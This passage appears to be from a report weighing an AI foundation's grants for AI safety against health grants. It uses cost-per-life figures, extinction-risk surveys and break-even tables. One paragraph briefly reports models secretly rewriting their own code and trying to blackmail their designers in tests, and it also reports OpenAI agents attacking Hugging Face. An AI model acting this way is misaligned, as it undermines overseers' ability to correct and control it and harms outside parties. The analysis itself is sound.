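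Twenty grants of $108 million would use more than $2 billion, so automation increases how much money the field could spend, but it doesn't remove the shortage of people. If one pilot in five reached the third stage, twenty large grants would require a hundred pilot teams, each with researchers good enough to notice when the AI was cheating.

The Foundation may also be able to do some of this work cheaply, using its free access to OpenAI's models. That would be good for research but would make it harder to spend billions. Buying the same computing from OpenAI would easily use up the budget, but much of the money would go back to the company.

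### How fast the safety budget could grow

The evidence supports increasing the Foundation's safety spending quickly from its present level, with checks along the way, but not starting at $2.5 billion. Coefficient Giving's technical team more than tripled its spending in a year with no obvious collapse in quality, so doubling the Foundation's safety budget each year seems reasonable. At that rate, a budget of $250 million in 2027 would reach $2 billion in 2030 and total $3.75 billion over the four years.

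The Foundation should decide whether to double its budget again by looking at its weakest grants. Each year, it could ask reviewers who aren't seeking its money to examine the grants it almost rejected. If most of those were producing useful work, the budget could double. Otherwise, the board could hold the budget steady and spend more of it on training and new organizations.

Someone who expects AGI within two years would want to spend faster and accept more waste, which the Foundation can afford. But spending that quickly could do more damage than the waste itself. Good researchers might spend their time reviewing poor proposals, and people might leave secure jobs for projects that closed a year later. Something like that happened in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and its new charitable fund shut down.

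The projects that are easiest to fund quickly are fairly small. Giving $10 million to each of Scott Alexander's five organizations, funding the other 41 projects on AISI's shortlist, and paying for ten automated research pilots would cost roughly $125 million. Coefficient Giving's backlog would surely add more, but this is still far less than billions.

None of this determines what share of the Foundation's money should eventually go to safety. A safety budget of $2 billion in 2030 would be half of a $4 billion total but less than a quarter of $8.4 billion. The board could start with $250 million whether it intends to give safety most of its money or never more than a tenth.

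## Comparing a dollar for safety with a dollar for health

A foundation that can afford both alignment laboratories and drug trials has to decide where its next dollar should go. Malaria prevention is a useful benchmark for both because researchers have measured its effects better than those of almost anything else a charity can fund. The OpenAI Foundation probably couldn't lawfully give money just for malaria nets, but it can ask whether its grants do as much good per dollar as nets would.

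### What it costs to save a life

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts the cost of saving a life at between $3,500 for vitamin A supplements and $5,500 for malaria nets. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, GiveWell directed $427 million to charities that year and expects the money to save about 86,000 lives, at a similar average cost of about $5,000 each.

A mosquito net costs about $6, but saving a life costs far more because most people who get a net would have survived without it (GiveWell, 2021). Nets also tear, mosquitoes become resistant to the insecticide, and some families don't use their nets properly. GiveWell also allows for the chance that somebody else would have paid for the nets.

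GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* gives an example from Nigeria, where children take preventive medicine during the malaria season. Each child needs about 4.4 monthly treatments at $1.37 each, or about $6, so $3,000 covers about 500 children. About 70 percent of child malaria deaths happen in that season, and the medicine prevents 46 percent of those deaths, or roughly a third of the year's total. If three of the 500 children would otherwise have died of malaria, the medicine saves one of them.

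GiveWell describes its estimates as often highly uncertain, even though they draw on many studies. They are also averages, and its weakest grants in 2025 did about half as much good per dollar. GiveWell's grants that year were on average about 16 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, but it would consider grants that were only eight times as cost-effective. An extra $1 billion from the OpenAI Foundation would mostly pay for projects near that threshold, at perhaps $10,000 per life saved.

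### The break-even point

At $5,000 per life, $1 billion for health saves 200,000 lives. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so $1 billion for safety would save as many lives on average if it cut the chance of human extinction by 1 in 41,000, or 0.0024 percentage points (from 1 percent to 0.9976 percent, for example). For a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity, it would have to cut the risk by ten times as much, or 0.024 percentage points. If an extra $1 billion for health saved a life for every $10,000, safety grants would have to cut either risk by only half as much.

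Nobody can measure whether safety grants save lives. Researchers can compare villages that have bed nets with villages that don't, but they have only one world to study, and no one would survive an extinction to collect data. Funders can only measure earlier steps. For example, Coefficient Giving paid for Cybench, a test of AI models' hacking skills that has become a standard check before the release of advanced models. To estimate how many lives this saves, Coefficient Giving would have to guess how often the test finds a danger that other tests would miss, how often the company then fixes it, and how often the unfixed model would have killed everyone. If each of the three guesses were ten times too high, the estimate would be a thousand times too high.

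The break-even figure is still useful because a director who refuses to guess how much the grants would cut the risk still has to choose between safety and health. On this comparison, giving nothing to safety makes sense only if the director believes the grants would cut the risk by less than 1 in 41,000.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

Estimates of the danger vary widely, partly because people are estimating different things. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 percent and the average was 16.2 percent. But people could lose control of their future without dying, so the figure for extinction alone should be lower.

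In a newer survey, conducted in May and June 2026, a panel of experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and at 10 percent if AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. Without either assumption, experts put the chance at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

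People who work on advanced AI often give much higher estimates. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of extinction in the next few decades at 25 percent. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) quotes Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as giving about 50 percent. He also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts the chance at 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Paul Christiano's estimate is for an irreversible loss of control, which he puts at 15 percent over three years.

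Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them. She is right that there are no past AI extinctions from which to calculate a probability. The estimates also depend heavily on who answers. The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave an average of 50.5 percent before it began, presumably because worried people were more likely to attend.

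Better forecasters can't easily settle the matter either. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent. Most of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. That record may not be a good reason to favor their estimate. In an earlier tournament, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Accuracy over three years also may not carry over to the rest of the century.

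The disagreement would matter less if AI companies could reliably show that their models were safe, but they can't. Coefficient Giving noted in 2025 that models in artificial tests had secretly rewritten their own code and tried to blackmail their designers. In July 2026, OpenAI took a week to discover that hundreds of its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. A company that can miss such an attack can't rule out subtler misbehavior. Still, people did eventually find out what the agents had done, and none of this shows that extinction is likely.

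A board could reasonably use 1 percent as the probability of extinction this century. That is below most of the experts' medians, and it should be, because a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity is more likely than one that kills everyone. The true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower.

### How much of the risk can grants remove?

Biosecurity offers some evidence on this, though it is only expert opinion. In a survey cited by Coefficient Giving, experts and superforecasters thought that AI as good as top virologists at certain laboratory problems would make a human-caused epidemic five times as likely each year. The median expert put the yearly risk of such an epidemic at 1.25 percent if AI let half of non-experts make influenza. That estimate fell by about two-thirds, to 0.4 percent, if AI companies also stopped users from getting around their safeguards and the law made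 DNA suppliers screen customers and orders. But companies and governments have to adopt those measures. A grant might pay to design the screening and make a law slightly more likely.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones has to assume how well spending works. In his main case, the chance of extinction over ten years is 1 percent, spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. He concludes that spending 15.8 percent of GDP on the problem every year for a decade would be worthwhile, even counting only people now alive.

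Jones compares safety with ordinary consumption, so his result isn't overwhelming support for safety grants. The United States produces about $29 trillion a year, so on his assumptions the first $1 billion would save around 1,000 lives worldwide on average, at about $1 million each. That is a tenth of the roughly $10 million at which American agencies value a life, but the same money spent on malaria prevention could save 200 times as many people. The same caution applies to *The Economics of p(doom)*, in which Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption each year to avoid even a low risk of extinction.

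However, Jones's model probably undervalues the first few billion dollars. In the model, they are only slightly more effective than money spent after trillions have already been spent, although a small field usually funds its best ideas first. Jones also gives a rough rule that fits small budgets better: if people spend 1 percent more on safety throughout the period, the risk falls by at least 0.01 percent of its current level. Donors expect to give AI safety about $1.85 billion in 2026, and another $1 billion spread over ten years would raise that by about 5.4 percent a year. By Jones's rule, this would cut a 1 percent risk by 0.00054 percentage points and save about 44,000 lives. If the risk were 5 percent, it would save about 220,000, slightly more than the same amount spent on malaria prevention.

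These two estimates come from the same paper and differ by a factor of more than 40. The higher estimate would fall if it included AI companies' own safety spending, since $100 million a year would then be a proportionally smaller increase. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varied assumptions. In a third of them, spending nothing was best, because the danger was small or money did little to reduce it.

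### Could a safety grant do harm?

A safety grant can also increase the risk. Alignment research makes models more useful to customers, so it can help a company earn money and train the next model sooner. A laboratory might train researchers who then leave to make AI more powerful. A company might release a dangerous model because a test wrongly indicated that it was safe.

The expert panel's answers allow a rough estimate of the harm a safety grant could do by speeding up AI. Suppose a grant made rapid AI progress 0.1 percentage points more likely. The panel's estimated chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is 8 percentage points higher with rapid progress than with slow progress, so the grant would raise that chance by 0.008 percentage points. If the catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, the added risk would amount to about 66,000 deaths on average.

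Rapid AI progress would also save lives. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. Making rapid progress 0.1 percentage points more likely would prevent about 1,150 deaths a year from those diseases. At that rate, it would take 57 years to make up for the 66,000 deaths, though AI might save many other people.

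The table shows how much the result depends on each input. The starting case assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction and a $1 billion grant program that changes that risk by 0.5 percent of its level, with a 10 percent chance that the program raises the risk instead of lowering it. The 0.5 percent is only an illustration. Each of the other rows changes one input.

| Case | Risk of extinction | Share of the risk the grants change | Chance that they increase it | Lives saved on average |
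|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 0.5% | 10% | 328,000 |
| Lower risk | 0.1% | 0.5% | 10% | 33,000 |
| Higher risk | 10% | 0.5% | 10% | 3.3 million |
| Less effective grants | 1% | 0.05% | 10% | 33,000 |
| More effective grants | 1% | 5% | 10% | 3.3 million |
| Harm more likely | 1% | 0.5% | 40% | 82,000 |
| Harm more likely than not | 1% | 0.5% | 60% | 82,000 lost |

Safety spending would save far more lives than the 200,000 saved by malaria prevention in two of these cases, and far fewer in several others. The board can't do much to improve its estimate of the overall risk, but it can learn something about the other two inputs. It could favor work that makes dangerous models easier to detect without making them more capable, and drop projects whose results no company or government is likely to use.

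### Medical research is uncertain too

Judging health spending by malaria prevention makes it look more predictable than it is. The OpenAI Foundation mostly funds research, and measurements save lives only after someone uses them to develop a treatment and patients receive it.

Suppose a future Alzheimer's treatment will save 500,000 lives a year, and $1 billion in research has a 10 percent chance of bringing it forward by a year. The research then saves 50,000 lives on average, a quarter as many as the same money would save through malaria prevention. If the research had a 20 percent chance of bringing the treatment forward by three years, it would save 300,000. No one knows which estimate is closer to the truth for the Foundation's grants. Counting deaths also leaves out much of what Alzheimer's does to people, so even a drug that saved no lives could be worth a lot.

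Medical research has a track record. Historians can trace which past grants led to vaccines, and a trial can show whether a new drug works. Safety researchers can show that a method stops a model from cheating on tests, but they can't use past cases to measure whether it makes human extinction from AI less likely, because there are none. So the benefits of medical research are easier to evaluate than those of safety research, though less certain than those of malaria prevention. Companies also have little reason to pay for open datasets like the Foundation's, which strengthens the case for funding them.

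Delivery is also uncertain. Many of the institute's forecasters doubted that treatments discovered by AI would prevent many deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in the near term, because the main obstacles are poverty and weak health systems. Someone who accepts this may prefer nets, or the Foundation's hepatitis C program, to another drug discovery project. GiveWell doesn't insist on certainty. In 2025 it gave 71 percent of its money to programs outside its best-established charities, including newer programs and research.

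### Should future people count?

People who agree on the numbers could still disagree about the choice, because they may give different weight to future people. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent everyone who would have lived later. If the board expected 100 future people for each person now alive and counted them equally, the break-even point would fall from 1 in 41,000 to about 1 in 4.1 million, and almost any useful safety grant would do more expected good than almost any health grant.

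People who give great weight to these future lives are called longtermists. Many others think that we should improve the lives of people who exist but have no duty to create more happy people. On their view, it is terrible for a child to die of malaria, but nobody is worse off if a child who would have been born in 2400 never exists. A middle position gives future people some weight. In Jones's main case, adding a future population as large as today's raises the best level of safety spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP.

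In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object that the longtermist argument could require people today to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more government spending on preventing catastrophes. They may well be right about governments, but a foundation that could save a life for $5,000 needs a better return on safety spending than a government that would pay $10 million to save one. The foundation's choice between safety and health may therefore depend on how much weight it gives future people.

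### Is a tiny chance good enough?

If each $1 billion cut the risk by exactly the break-even amount, the OpenAI Foundation could spend all $167 billion on safety and have only about a 0.4 percent chance of preventing an extinction that would otherwise happen. At $5,000 per life, the same money would save 33 million people through malaria prevention. Both choices would save the same number of people on average, but the safety spending would very probably save nobody. In practice, the cost of saving a life through malaria prevention would rise long before the foundation had spent the full amount.

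Some people think a charity should maximize the average result. Others would choose the 33 million lives, because they don't want to spend a fortune on something that will probably fail. They also have reason to distrust very small probabilities, because it is hard to tell a 1 in 41,000 chance from a 1 in 4 million chance by reasoning alone. People who love a project will tend to pick the larger number.

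A supporter of safety can reply that no single grant has to save the world. If all AI safety work together lowers the risk from 5 percent to 4 percent, humanity benefits substantially, and each grant deserves a small share of the credit. People accept the same reasoning when they vote. This is a good reply as long as there is evidence that the whole effort works, but it doesn't justify funding a project that would contribute nothing even if the rest of the field succeeded.

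### Do people in need come first?

Many people feel a stronger duty to someone they can see is in trouble than to an unknown person who might be. If miners are trapped underground, a town will spend far more to rescue them than it spent to prevent the accident. On this view, the Foundation should help sick and poor people before it funds work to prevent a disaster that may never happen.

This argument favors treatment much more than prevention. When 500 Nigerian children take medicine to prevent malaria, nobody learns which child it saved. A hepatitis C patient who has dropped out of care is identifiable, but most of the people who would benefit from an Alzheimer's dataset in 2040 don't yet know they will be ill. Anyone who rejects safety research because its beneficiaries are unknown should have the same doubts about much of the Foundation's science program.

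Another version of the argument is that the worst off should come first. A child who dies at three loses more than a person who dies at 80, and a poor family can't afford to protect itself from danger. That is a good reason to choose malaria prevention over research on diseases of old age, but a weaker reason to choose it over preventing extinction, which would kill the poorest children along with everyone else.

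### Before or after AGI

Some people would fund safety now and health later. Research on controlling AGI is most useful before anyone builds it. If AGI arrives safely, AI systems may be able to do much of the remaining safety work, and if it kills everyone, later funding can't help. A malaria net bought in 2045, by contrast, will still protect a child if malaria still exists.

Health money can also become less useful over time. Under rapid AI progress, the panel's median expert expects deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to fall from about 2.5 million in 2023 to 500,000 in 2050. The remaining deaths might be harder to prevent, so each dollar could save fewer people. GiveWell also expects its opportunities to become less cost-effective as it funds the best ones. But people die while a foundation waits, and a larger budget later can't help them. Delaying health grants makes sense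 only if the money grows faster than the cost of saving a life. OpenAI's shares might grow that fast, but they might also collapse.

Safety money may also still be useful after AGI arrives. A company could build a well-behaved system and then a more capable one that behaves badly, or another country could build an unsafe system a few years later. So timing is a reason to make safety grants sooner, but it doesn't justify stopping health grants until AGI arrives.

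The expected date of AGI affects how much safety spending the Foundation should bring forward. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert's date for AI that outperforms highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation was 2050, assuming it comes this century. A ten-year research program could finish well before then. In Jones's model, if the danger comes in five years instead of ten, the best yearly spending rises only from 15.8 to 16.9 percent of GDP, and the total falls by almost half because the spending lasts fewer years. The Foundation should therefore spend somewhat faster on safety if it expects AGI soon, but not necessarily more overall.

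### Why split the money?

A small donor who wants to save as many lives as possible should usually give everything to the best cause, because a $100 gift won't change which cause is best. But the OpenAI Foundation is so rich that its grants can use up the best opportunities. This is especially likely in AI safety, because the field can only grow so fast.

Suppose the board divides $1 billion into four equal parts. Each part spent on health would save 50,000 lives. The first part spent on safety would save 200,000 lives on average, and each further part half as many as the one before. The table compares the possible budgets.

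| Safety | Health | Lives saved on average |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1 billion | 200,000 |
| $250 million | $750 million | 350,000 |
| $500 million | $500 million | 400,000 |
| $750 million | $250 million | 400,000 |
| $1 billion | $0 | 375,000 |

Splitting the money evenly or giving safety $750 million saves more people than spending everything on either cause. Safety should get all the money if its grants are ten times as effective as the board assumed, and none if they are a tenth as effective. But when the board can't tell which is true, the first $250 million for safety is the easiest to justify, because it pays for the strongest projects. It would also help the board learn whether to spend the next $250 million.

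A board can also split its money because it is unsure about the moral questions, but averaging the competing views won't produce an even split. Suppose the directors think there is only a 10 percent chance that future people matter morally, and expect 100 future people for each person now alive. On average, they would count about 90 billion people, 11 times the present population, so they would put much of the budget toward safety because of a view they think is unlikely.

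The alternative is to give each plausible view a share of the budget and spend it on the grants that are best by that view's standards. Coefficient Giving's budget looks much like this, since it expects to commit about $1 billion each to AI and GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. The shares can change from year to year. People who care most about catastrophe would value money before AGI, while those who care most about disease might accept a smaller share now for a larger one later, if they trusted the board to deliver it.

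This approach suits a charity that is supposed to serve all of humanity, because people disagree on these questions too. But it doesn't justify a grant that would rank poorly under every view, such as the one for a jazz workshop's concert archive.
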